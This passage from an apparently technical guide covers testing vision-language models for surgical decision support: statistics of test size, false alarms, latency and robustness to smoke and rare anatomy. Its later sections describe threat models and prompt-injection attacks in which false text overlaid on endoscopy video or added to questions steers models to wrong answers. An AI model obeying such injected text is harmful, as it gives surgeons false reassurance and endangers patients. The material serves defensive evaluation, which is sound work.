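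In an operating room, a model with this habit would be right most of the time, because surgeons mostly use instruments in the usual way. It would tend to fail in the cases the hospital bought it for, when a surgeon does something unusual, such as applying current with the bipolar forceps to the wrong structure.

Cheng and colleagues used heat maps, which estimate the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's output, to look for a similar problem. They tested four models that match pictures to written descriptions and cannot hold a conversation. In two videos of gallbladder surgery, they selected the frames in which a model had correctly named both the instrument and its action. In 19% to 59% of those frames, depending on the model and the video, the most influential area did not include any part of the instrument.

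This heat-map evidence is weaker than SurgCheck's. Cheng and colleagues drew each map for a second, shorter prompt that mentioned only the action, so the map may not reflect what produced the original answer. The tissue around an instrument can also be good evidence of what the instrument is doing. A heat map that highlights the right place wouldn't prove sound reasoning either, so a developer should not offer heat maps as the main evidence in a safety case.

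Models can also overlook a danger they would recognise if asked about it directly. In *OR-VSKC*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited objects that don't belong in an operating room, such as a mobile phone, a cat or a teddy bear, into pictures from room cameras. They then asked models whether there were "any unsafe or unreasonable factors" and checked whether the answer identified the object as a hazard. On 509 images made by a panel of clinicians and AI specialists, GPT-4o (2024) identified the hazard in 73% and GPT-5.2 (2025) in 87%. On 204 images from a different set of room recordings, the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash reached 91% and 90%, but the smaller GPT-5.4-nano reached only 32%.

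Zhao and colleagues attribute the misses to a gap between vision and knowledge. The same model may correctly answer that there is a phone in the picture and that phones are a hazard near the sterile field, yet fail to mention the phone when asked about safety in general. However, their accuracy figures don't separate these misses from any in which the model didn't recognise the object. Room cameras don't show the inside of the abdomen, so these scores are poor evidence about retained sponges. They are still a reason for the software to prompt the model with specific questions such as "Is a sponge visible?" instead of "Is anything wrong?"

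The models also ranked differently on the two sets of room images. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a lightweight model, found 33% of the hazards in the first set and 80% in the second, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 65% and then 31%. A developer who had chosen between them using the first set would have picked the worse model for the second.

Developers can run most of these checks on their own test set in an afternoon. They can hide the video, remove instrument names from the questions, and swap in a clip whose correct answer is the opposite. If the CVS checker still displays "visible" for the same criteria when an inflamed dissection replaces a clean one, its accuracy on the original clips is weak evidence that it relies on the video.

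### Leaked videos and lopsided test sets

A model's score can be too high because the test video was in its training data. Surgical AI research depends on a few public collections, and the same operations appear in collections with different names. Mayer and colleagues used a question set with images from Cholec80, and Cheng and colleagues used a set of instrument locations with images from the same source. That instrument set overlaps with CholecT45, a collection of labelled actions, and Cheng and colleagues used two videos that appear in both. Researchers who train a model on one collection and test it on another may therefore be testing it on the same patients.

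Jiang and colleagues trained Surg-R1 on some of the collections that also supplied its public tests. They report that they kept the training and test data strictly apart. This separation works only if no patient in the test data appears in any of the 23 training datasets. If the model is trained on the frame at 10:01 of an operation and tested on the frame at 10:02, it has practically seen the answer.

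With a commercial VLM, the developer usually can't check for leakage, because the provider doesn't disclose its training data in enough detail. That data may well include public research videos and surgical lectures from the web. The best protection is to test on video that has never left the hospital. However, privacy rules prevented Jiang and colleagues from uploading their video from five hospitals to GPT-5.1 or Gemini, so their comparison with commercial models uses only public data. A developer that wants to build on such a model needs an agreement with the provider and the hospital that permits private testing and bars the provider from training on the clips.

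The mix of cases matters as much as their source. Every scored image in OR-VSKC contains a hazard, so a model could do well on it even if it described many safe objects as dangerous. OR-VSKC therefore can't be used to measure how often a model gives false alarms, and neither can the clip sets of Zhang and colleagues, which contain only positive cases.

When one answer is much more common than the other, a model can also score well by repeating it. Jiang and colleagues report that Surg-R1 assessed CVS with 92.5% accuracy at West China Hospital and 87.4% at Nanfang Hospital, which they describe as approaching expert level. But on one of the three criteria at West China, four other models all scored exactly 84.34%, most likely because each gave the more common answer for every image. Surg-R1 scored 84.82% on that criterion. On another it scored 97.1%, against 85.0% for the next best model, so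 the average combines a good result with one that may be close to worthless.

At Nanfang, five models, including Surg-R1, tied at 89.66% on the same criterion. Every model's accuracy on each single criterion there is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests that the test set had only 29 images and that the tied models were right on 26 of them.

A model can score high accuracy by favoring the more common answer. A developer can reveal this by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each criterion, along with the score of a program that always gives the more common answer. For the critical view of safety (CVS) checker, a test set in which nearly every criterion is met has too few unmet criteria to estimate how often the checker wrongly reports that a criterion is met.

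### How many cases are enough

A system that is right only 74.1% of the time still has a 5% chance (0.741¹⁰) of getting ten out of ten test cases right. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy after a perfect score is therefore 74%. Even a perfect score on the ten bleeding-free clips of Zhang and colleagues can't show with 95% confidence that specificity is above 74%.

To show an accuracy of at least *p* without a single error, the number of cases has to be at least

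*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

This gives 59 cases for 95% and 299 for 99%. If the test allows an error or two, it needs more:

| Accuracy to be shown | Cases with no errors | Cases with one error | Cases with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The sample statement of use for the CVS checker allowed it to answer "visible" in at most 2% of cases where a criterion was not met. To show this, according to the third row, a developer needs to test at least 149 unmet criteria and get no wrong "visible" among them. Met criteria don't count towards the 149.

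The smallest test is often a bad choice because a good system can easily fail it. A system with a true accuracy of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting 59 cases right in a row. With 124 cases and two permitted errors, its chance of passing rises to 87%, and a pass is equally strong evidence. The developer has to fix the number of cases and permitted errors in advance, because adding cases until the total looks good will eventually pass a system that should fail.

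All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and in surgical video they often aren't. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but that doesn't turn 100 clips into 300 independent cases, because a clip that is hard on the first run is probably hard on the third. The small margins of error that You and colleagues report, mostly about half a point, cover only the variation between three runs on the same frames, not the larger uncertainty about how the model would do on other patients.

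Many clips from one patient cause the same problem. They share the anatomy, the surgeon, the camera and the degree of inflammation. A common correction divides the number of clips by the "design effect",

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of clips per patient and *ρ* describes how alike the results are within one patient, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Take 300 clips, ten from each of 30 patients, with *ρ* at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 300 clips are worth about 55 independent ones. A developer who got all 300 right might believe that this showed 99% accuracy, but it would fall just short of showing 95%.

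*ρ* is unknown before the test, so the safest plan is to recruit many patients and take few clips from each. For the CVS checker, this might mean one pedal press per operation. At the 2% limit, the developer would need at least 149 operations in which the chosen criterion was unmet when the surgeon pressed the pedal. If that happened in 30% of operations, as in the hazard analysis's invented example, the developer would need to record about 500 operations.

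### From clips to alarms per hour

A system with high specificity per clip can still give surgeons many false alarms per operation. If a system checks for bleeding in every 30-second window, it makes 120 checks an hour. With a specificity of 90%, it would raise 120 × 0.1 = 12 false alarms on average in an hour without bleeding. To average no more than one an hour, it needs a specificity of at least 1 − 1/120, or about 99.2%.

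Checking more often makes the requirement stricter. The last column shows what happens if the system checks every five seconds to catch bleeding sooner:

| Specificity per check | False alarms an hour, checking every 30 seconds | False alarms an hour, checking every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 72 |
| 95% | 6 | 36 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 99.2% | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The surgeon may notice fewer separate alarms than this, since a puddle of old blood can trigger several checks in a row and the software can merge them into one. But a product that also detects sponges, needles and specimen bags produces false alarms from every task. Four detectors that each give one false alarm an hour interrupt the team every 15 minutes on average. Trials with people are needed to find out how surgeons respond to that.

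A simple way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only after two positive windows in a row. This would cut a 10% false alarm rate per window to 1% if errors were independent, but the reduction is usually smaller because the same shadow or stain is often still in the picture 30 seconds later. The rule also delays every correct warning by 30 seconds and misses any bleeding that shows in only one window.

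Short clips are a poor basis for estimating alarms per hour. Ten 30-second clips without bleeding would add up to only five minutes of surgery. Whole operations are better because they include the long uneventful stretches, camera cleaning and instrument changes that clip collections tend to lack. If false alarms occur at random, three hours without one would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one an hour. With ten false alarms, showing this would take 17 hours. In practice, false alarms cluster in difficult operations, so those hours should come from many patients.

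### How old the advice is

A correct warning is useless if it arrives too late. The delay between an event and the warning has four main parts:

delay = wait for the window to end + transmission + computation + display.

Suppose bleeding starts ten seconds into a 30-second window, and the model runs in a remote data centre. The following times are invented but plausible:

| Step | Duration | Time since the bleeding started |
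|---|---|---|
| The window ends | 20 s | 20 s |
| The system uploads 30 pictures (3 megabytes at 20 megabits a second) | 1.2 s | 21.2 s |
| The model computes its answer | 4 s | 25.2 s |
| The warning appears | 0.1 s | 25.3 s |

Most of the 25 seconds comes from waiting for the window to end, so a model twice as fast would save only two seconds. If the bleeding starts two seconds before the end of a window, it may appear in only two of the 30 pictures, and the model may miss it. If it does, the next window ends 30 seconds later, and the warning arrives about 37 seconds after the bleeding began.

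The CVS checker avoids this wait because the surgeon starts it with a pedal and the last 30 seconds of video are already in memory. Its advice can still be out of date by the time the surgeon reads it. If the answer takes two seconds and stays on the screen for ten, a surgeon who glances at it just before it disappears is relying on video that is 12 to 42 seconds old. A developer should therefore test whether the model gives too much weight to a good view early in the clip that the surgeon has since lost.

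Overlapping windows can shorten the wait for results during continuous monitoring. The system might analyse the last 30 seconds of video every five seconds. This takes six times as much computing as using separate 30-second windows, and the system must finish each analysis before the next one is due. If each analysis takes eight seconds and the computer handles one at a time, it will have finished only 75 of 120 requests after ten minutes. Clearing the other 45 takes six minutes, so the answer to the newest request will arrive six minutes after the request was made. The software should discard old requests and tell the team that monitoring has fallen behind.

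Methods that improve accuracy can also slow a model down. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. At 50 pieces of text a second, a 500-piece explanation takes ten seconds, while "yes" alone takes a fraction of a second. Perez and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a high level of reasoning, so the models might not reach the same accuracy within a two-second limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Surg-R1's reasoning makes it slower than a model that answers directly, and that it needs further work before real-time use, but they don't report the length of the delay.

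The developer therefore has to measure speed and accuracy together, with the same model version, settings and number of pictures. One way to measure the whole delay is to point the endoscope at a running clock, make a test object appear, and film the clock and the monitor together until the warning shows. Repeating this during a busy day on the hospital network gives a range of delays. The safety case should set a separate limit for the slow end of that range, because a system that checks 120 times an hour will have a delay in the slowest 1% about once an hour.

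## Test on poor images and unusual anatomy

A model that meets its limits on clear video can still fail, even without an attack, when smoke fills the abdomen or a patient's ducts branch in an unusual way. The usual cause is distribution shift, meaning the video in use differs from the video the developers used to train and test the model.

### Why accuracy falls

Some shifts damage the picture, such as smoke from electrical instruments that cut and seal tissue, blood on the lens, reflections from wet tissue, blur from fast camera movements, and frames dropped by a bad connection. Others leave the picture sharp but change its appearance. Jiang and colleagues name colour temperature, camera angle and each hospital's surgical habits. For example, some surgeons free the gallbladder from the top down, and some inject a dye that glows under near-infrared light. Such differences may partly explain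 why Surg-R1 recognised the phase of surgery far less often at Renji Hospital than in Strasbourg.

A damaged picture can mislead a model because it is unfamiliar or because the information is gone. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, separated the two. They had a surgical robot repeat the same movements over animal tissue in a clear view, in artificial fog, with fake blood and in dim light. Task-specific models then outlined the instruments. The score is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for one that misses the instruments entirely. These are the results for one model, UNet++:

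| Test condition | Trained on clear video only | Trained on the test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Blood | 0.931 | 0.965 |
| Smoke | 0.866 | 0.966 |
| Low light | 0.782 | 0.940 |

Training on images with smoke or blood nearly closed the performance gap, so most of that loss came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images. A gap remained in low light because dark images contain less information. More training data can fix the problem with smoke and blood, but for low light the software needs a way to display "cannot assess". The test used only three recorded sequences, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

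Ding and colleagues also tested SAM 3, a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes. It scored 0.61 on clear video and 0.002 in low light. General-purpose VLMs may handle other kinds of image damage better. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), which tested them on everyday photographs, describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets include such images, but more sensitive to noise, blur and snow.

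Poor pictures can also make a detector go quiet. Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, trained a task-specific model to find early tumours in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They tested it on 117 new patients, with three real video frames of the same spot from each patient:

| Picture quality | Sensitivity | Specificity |
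|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 67% |
| Moderate | 62% | 78% |
| Low | 47% | 83% |

Jong and colleagues suggest that the model treated blur and bad light as signs of healthy tissue, since neither is a feature of a tumour. A bleeding detector that did the same would raise fewer alarms when the surgeon's view was worst.

### Endo-C6: six corruptions of endoscopy video

*On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in surgical VLMs. Its benchmark, Endo-C6, adds one of six artificial corruptions to ordinary clips: defocus, fog, shot noise (grain), motion blur, packet loss (data missing after transmission) or smoke. Each corruption has a single, high severity.

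The three models, SurgVLP, HecVLP and PeskaVLP, match video to written labels and do not generate text. The researchers tested them on phases of gallbladder removal (the CholecT50 collection), findings in the digestive tract (Kvasir) and actions in rectal surgery (TEMSET-24K).

The team reports 294 evaluations, covering every combination of seven model set-ups, three collections, seven conditions (one clean and six corrupted) and two levels of coverage, with the corruption in half or all of the frames. Four of the seven set-ups are versions of the team's own adapted model, so the three existing models account for 126 evaluations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on gallbladder surgery.

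| Condition | SurgVLP | HecVLP | PeskaVLP | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.2 | 44.4 | 39.2 | 47.1 |
| Defocus | 16.2 | 19.0 | 24.3 | 42.1 |
| Fog | 21.9 | 32.5 | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| Shot noise | 11.4 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 42.7 |
| Motion blur | 7.4 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Packet loss | 11.6 | 17.4 | 13.3 | 46.3 |
| Smoke | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 38.9 |
| Mean of the six | 12.6 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 38.3 |
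| Worst of the six | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 |

Random guessing among seven phases would be right about 14% of the time, so all three existing models did worse than guessing in smoke. The mean is a poor summary of these results. PeskaVLP, for example, had a mean of 17.5, but it lost less than two points in fog and almost all of its accuracy in smoke.

The adapted model, RobustEndoCLIP, is SurgVLP with 1,024 newly trained values in its last visual layer. For each collection, the team trained it on 16% of the clean training data and no corrupted video. On gallbladder surgery, this tripled the mean score under corruption but raised accuracy on clean video by only seven points. Under motion blur, the model still scored barely better than guessing.

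The benefit is harder to interpret on the other two collections. In Kvasir, adaptation raised accuracy on clean data from 13.8% to 36.5%, but the adapted model scored only 11.4% in smoke and 13.5% with motion blur, about the same as SurgVLP before adaptation (10.9% and 14.8%). On TEMSET-24K, the existing models scored below 6% even on clean clips. The adapted model reached 26.7% on clean clips and 26.9% on corrupted ones, so its gain came mainly from learning the task.

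Endo-C6 is good evidence that severe smoke or blur can wipe out a surgical VLM's accuracy, but a poor basis for predicting a product's error rate. The gallbladder test set contains only five videos, and Kvasir consists of single images, which can't show how a corruption develops over time. The paper gives no human scores on the corrupted clips, so surgeons may have been unable to read some of them too. Rashid and colleagues leave testing of text-generating models to future work.

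### Whether models notice a bad picture

A wrong answer on an unreadable image is less dangerous if the model also reports that the image is unreadable. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this on brain MRI scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with 100 normal and 100 diseased images of each type. The researchers added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at two strengths, a weak one that left the image interpretable and a strong one meant to make a diagnosis impossible. The models dated from 2023 to 2025 and included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the medical model MedGemma.

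| Image type | Accuracy, unaltered | Relative change, weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal scan | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy, so X-ray accuracy fell from 60.4% to about 54%. Half the images were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored 50%, and the models lost more than half of their small advantage over it. Some individual results changed by more than the averages, in both directions. Noise cut the X-ray accuracy of one medical model, BiomedCLIP, by 38.5%, while cropping improved one Claude version's accuracy on brain scans by 13.3%, probably because it removed empty background.

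The answer format strongly affected how often the model gave a warning. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of brain scans with strong noise when Cheng and colleagues let it answer freely, but 5% when they restricted it to a category such as "normal" or "diseased". The critical view of safety (CVS) checker also has a short fixed list of outputs, so its developer should test how often the model uses "cannot assess".

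The study provides no direct evidence on surgical video, and its scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, which lowered the scores of cautious models. It did include a small test on retinal photographs with real artefacts. Most models lost accuracy on the slightly degraded photographs, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41%. But MedGemma also flagged 78% of the photographs that specialists had judged ungradable.

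### Rare anatomy

A model can misread unusual anatomy even when the image is clear. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) matches 100 images of rare anatomy from public medical sources with 100 images of typical anatomy. The set covers seven kinds of imaging, including X-ray, ultrasound and ordinary photographs. Clinicians and data scientists wrote simple questions with checkable answers, such as how many kidneys or fingers are visible, and chose rare cases in which the right answer differs from the usual one. They removed any markings that revealed the answer.

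The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students answered the same questions. The bias rate in the table is the share of rare-anatomy images given the answer that would be right for typical anatomy.

| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
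| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |

The models often answered from what is typical instead of what the image showed. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, they answered "two" in 96% of cases. In another experiment, researchers told GPT-5 that an image probably showed rare anatomy and suggested an answer. Correct suggestions raised its accuracy on rare images from 44% to 95%, while wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy on typical images from 80% to 42%. The prompt strongly influenced the answer even when it contradicted the image.

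The obvious remedies helped little. In one family of models, the largest version scored 25.9% on rare anatomy and the smallest 25.0%. More reasoning changed the scores of three leading models by 1 to 4 points. A warning that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points and lowered the score of the eighth. Given "Unsure" as an option, models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

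Clinical questions produced the opposite error. The researchers used 70 images to ask which of two decisions was right, such as whether a birth needed a second resuscitation team. GPT-5 was right for 89% of the rare cases but only 23% of the typical ones, because it tended to choose the more cautious option whatever the image showed. A CVS checker with that tendency would look safe in a test on difficult anatomy but would display "not confirmed" for nearly all other patients. Developers therefore need to include both typical and rare cases in the same test.

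These images don't come from keyhole surgery, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But the third CVS criterion, that two and only two structures enter the gallbladder, also requires counting. If a patient has an extra duct and the model reports the usual two structures instead of the number in the image, the software will wrongly display "visible".

A test set of consecutive operations will probably miss rare anatomy. Mayer and colleagues report that about 1 in 10,000 people have situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored and the gallbladder lies on the left. A set of 500 operations has about a 5% chance of including such a patient. The developer therefore has to search archives for rare anatomy or exclude it in the intended-use statement. Exclusion works for situs inversus, which a scan can reveal before surgery, but not for an unusual duct that the surgeon discovers during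 the operation.

### A test procedure

The intended-use statement supplies the list of conditions. For each one, surgeons who don't see the model's answers should watch the degraded clips and decide whether they could still judge the anatomy. Their decision sets the severity grade and the correct output. A software setting such as "noise level 5" has no clinical meaning by itself. For the CVS checker, the list might begin like this:

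| Condition | Mild: a correct answer is required | Severe: "cannot assess" is required |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Thin haze, with the ducts still visible | The ducts disappear for most of the clip |
| Blood on the lens | A drop at the edge of the picture | A film across the centre |
| Glare | Small bright spots on wet tissue | White patches over the ducts |
| Motion blur | One quick camera movement | No steady view in 30 seconds |
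| Dropped frames | Two of 30 pictures missing | A frozen picture |

The developer then reports the results for each condition and severity separately, with the worst result next to the mean. The invented results below show why. The checker has been tested on 1,000 unmet criteria that surgeons could still judge, and the limit for wrongly answering "visible" is 2%.

| Condition | Unmet criteria | Wrong "visible" | Rate |
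|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Mild motion blur | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Mild glare | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| Mild smoke | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

If the cases are independent, 12 errors in 1,000 put the overall rate below 2% with 95% confidence. The system passes, even though it gives false reassurance in one out of five smoky cases. At a hospital where a quarter of the cases are smoky, the overall rate would be about 5%.

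The perfect result for glare is weak evidence, because showing that a system meets the 2% limit takes at least 149 error-free cases for each condition. Requiring a pass in every condition also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has an 87% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 25% chance of passing all ten. This can be fixed by planning a larger test for each condition in advance, rather than going back to an average across conditions.

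Models should also be evaluated separately by age and sex, and for patients with inflamed gallbladders, earlier abdominal surgery, obesity or unusual ducts. The surgical team can't always tell which group a case belongs to. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested a task-specific CVS checker on 300 videos, each rated by three experts. They first set its threshold in the standard way, to keep wrong confirmations at 10% of inadequate views on average. Among 39 disputed videos, which one expert accepted but the panel rejected, the checker wrongly confirmed 8, or 21%.

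Wrong confirmations are concentrated among disputed views because a good model scores a disputed view higher than a plainly bad one, so the disputed views cross the threshold first. Xiang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a more accurate model with the same average limit can make this worse. They then chose a stricter threshold that had to hold separately for disputed videos, camera makers and countries. It cut the wrong confirmations to 2 of 39, but it also reduced the share of adequate views that the checker confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. A developer has to decide whether surgeons would still use such a system.

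The safest way to test a model's performance at new hospitals is to exclude all operations from the test hospitals from the training data. If operations from one hospital appear in both the training and test data, the model can score better because it has learned that hospital's cameras and habits. Choosing a prompt or a threshold also counts as training, so the developer must not use the test hospitals for that either. The developer should report results separately for each hospital, since even many operations from one hospital test the model at only one new site.

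The choice of hospitals matters too. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* notes that experts at academic hospitals recorded the data for nearly every endoscopic AI system, but general endoscopists in community centres do most of the routine checks for this disease. The 2026 review *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* cites variable image quality as one reason AI for Barrett's oesophagus has yet to reach routine practice.

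For CVS, *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (2025) offers a broader starting point and scores robustness as well as accuracy. Its 1,000 videos come from 54 institutions in 24 countries, but Xiang and colleagues found no record of the camera maker for 270 of them. A developer collecting new video should record the camera, processor and software version from the start, so that all the video from a given camera can be held out for testing.

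### Synthetic and real corruptions

Artificial corruptions are easy to produce and allow a fair comparison, because the developer can add smoke, blur and glare in turn to images from the same 149 operations. Any change in the answers then comes from the corruption. The effect of real smoke is harder to interpret because smoke appears while the surgeon is burning tissue, which also changes the position and use of the instruments.

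The evidence that synthetic corruptions resemble real ones is mixed, and most of it concerns training. Ding and colleagues trained UNet++ on images with computer-drawn smoke, red ellipses for blood, and artificial darkening, then tested it on images with physically produced versions of these conditions. The score rose from 0.866 to 0.942 in smoke and from 0.782 to 0.850 in low light, but hardly changed with blood. The same method brought only small gains on natural surgical video, where a different model had already seen real smoke and blood in training.

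Jong and colleagues had less success, as training with simulated blur and bad lighting did not substantially improve their tumour detector's robustness. A combination of real video frames of varied quality, earlier training on five million endoscopic images and a new model design raised sensitivity on low-quality frames from 47% to 78%. They point out that image filters can't imitate a poorly cleaned or poorly expanded gullet. In gallbladder surgery, the equivalents might be clotted blood over the ducts or a gallbladder that the assistant isn't holding taut.

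Physical simulation is a useful compromise. Dimming a real lamp also makes the camera's sensor noisier, whereas darkening a finished picture does not reproduce this effect. Paired recordings of real smoke are also becoming available. In *Seeing Through Smoke*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a surgical robot to collect 5,817 pairs of smoky and smoke-free images, alongside more than 80,000 synthetic pairs, to train and test smoke-removal software. A developer could run a VLM on the real and synthetic pairs and check whether smoke reduces its accuracy by a similar amount in both. None of the studies above made that comparison for a surgical VLM.

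Until someone does, a failure on synthetic smoke should count for more than a pass. A failure on a clip that surgeons can still judge reveals a weakness worth investigating, but a model that passes must still pass on real smoky clips from the held-out hospitals.

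## Test against deliberate manipulation

Results on damaged pictures don't predict results under attack. Smoke and blur affect good and bad views alike, but an attacker can search for the one change that makes the software display "visible" when the anatomy isn't clear. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested both image damage and attacks on 344 photographs of skin lesions, with two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med. Blur and compression lowered balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 74% to 66%. False text in the picture lowered it to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

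### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, which parts they can reach and what they know about it. The developer has to write it before testing, because accuracy under attack is meaningful only for a stated set of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues name two kinds of attacker: criminals who extort money with ransomware, and states that want to disrupt another country's hospitals. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, add malicious insiders. An extortionist gets paid only if the hospital notices the attack, so they may lock the system. Someone who wants to harm a particular patient would prefer that the surgeon receive a wrong answer that looks like normal advice.

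The route into the system determines what an attacker can change:

| Route | What an attacker could change | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the endoscopy unit and the model | The model's copy of the video | An insider, or an intruder on the hospital network |
| Software that sends the question | The typed question or the developer's standing instructions | Someone who has infected a hospital computer |
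| Cloud service | The video, the question or the answer | An intruder at the provider, or one of its staff |
| Device update | The model itself, in many hospitals at once | An intruder at the developer or a supplier |
| Training data | What the model learns | Anyone who can add to a collection the developer uses |

Some of these attacks take little skill. Clusmann and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension can alter a question that staff send through a web page. The critical view of safety (CVS) checker is less exposed to this attack because the surgeon presses a pedal and can't type anything. But the developer's instructions are still sent with every clip, and an intruder could change those.

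If the model receives a second copy of the video, an attacker who alters only that copy can overlay anything on it while the surgeon's monitor shows the unaltered video. An attacker who intercepts the model's answer before it reaches the screen can change "not confirmed" to "visible" without misleading the model. Even a model that resists every attack on its input can't prevent this, so measuring accuracy under attack covers only part of the danger.

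What attackers know determines which methods they can use. Clusmann and colleagues needed no knowledge of a model's inner workings, only the ability to change its input. In *When Background Matters* (2026), Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues assumed a better-informed attacker who knows the task and how such systems usually resize images, has other models to practise on, and can send the target model few or no queries. The most dangerous attacker has a copy of the model, which is realistic for products built, like Surg-R1, on models that anyone can download.

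Nobody knows how often such attacks will happen, and Zhang and colleagues report little evidence on how common they are or what harm they do. No such system appears to be authorised in the US yet, so an absence of reported incidents would not show that attacks are unlikely. Ransomware shows that criminals can get into hospital networks, but they usually lock or steal data rather than falsify medical advice. Breaking in is also getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, compromised a simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the institute's estimate that the quickest run cost $50 in computing.

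For the CVS checker, one entry in the threat model might read:

An insider or an intruder on the hospital network can alter the video sent to the model but not the answer it returns. The attacker can practise on a purchased copy of the product but has no access to the model's internals. The goal is to make the model answer "visible" when that answer is wrong.

Under this entry, the testers alter only the video, practise on an ordinary device first, and count the unmet criteria for which the software displays "visible".

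### False text in surgical video

The most direct evidence on surgery comes from Zhang and colleagues. They tested four models on 100 clips under six conditions, three times each, for a total of 7,200 questions. Each task had ten clips, except for CVS, which had ten each of good, intermediate and poor views. One condition left everything unaltered. In another, the researchers added a false statement to the typed question. In the other four, they printed a false status message on the first frame, the last frame, the first half of the clip or the whole clip. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

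| Model | Unaltered | False text in question | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |

Qwen 2.5-VL withheld 7% of its answers, and the researchers left these out of its scores.

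With the false text visible throughout, three of the four models scored between 16% and 24%. Picking at random from the permitted answers would score about 40%, and a model that always followed the text would score zero, because the text contradicted the right answer in every clip. If the text had only distracted the models, their scores should have drifted towards 40%. The lower scores mean that the text steered these three to a particular wrong answer.

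The 50 clips that test for bleeding, polyps or retained objects cannot reveal the opposite fault, a bias towards "yes". The right answer is "yes" in every one of them, so a program that always answered "yes" would look perfectly robust.

The models were unfit for rating CVS even before any attack. On unaltered clips, three of the four misrated more than a third of the poor views, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, misrated 17%.

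False text in the question is also hard to interpret as an attack, because developers train models to take account of what users tell them, and the text looks like information from the user. A surgeon who mistakenly types that there has been no bleeding may get the same wrong answer as a victim of sabotage. The result is therefore also relevant to ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated note that the software adds to each question.

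Scores fell further the longer the false message stayed on the video, although showing it for half the clip lowered them nearly as much as showing it throughout. The results for single frames are less certain because most VLMs receive only a sample of the frames, so a model may never have received the altered one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen gives more weight to early frames, because a message in the last frame affected it less, but frame sampling could explain this equally well. A tester can check by logging which frames reach the model.

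The large drops are too big to be due to chance. A score of 50% on 100 independent clips has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, far less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 80%. The evidence for the small drops is weaker, because the statistical tests counted three runs on the same clip as three independent observations.

### Missed bleeding and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues then studied bleeding more closely, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. They printed a false "no bleeding" message on the first set and a false "bleeding" message on the second, for the whole clip in both cases. These are the percentages of correct answers:

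| Model | Bleeding, unaltered | Bleeding, false "no bleeding" | No bleeding, unaltered | No bleeding, false "bleeding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
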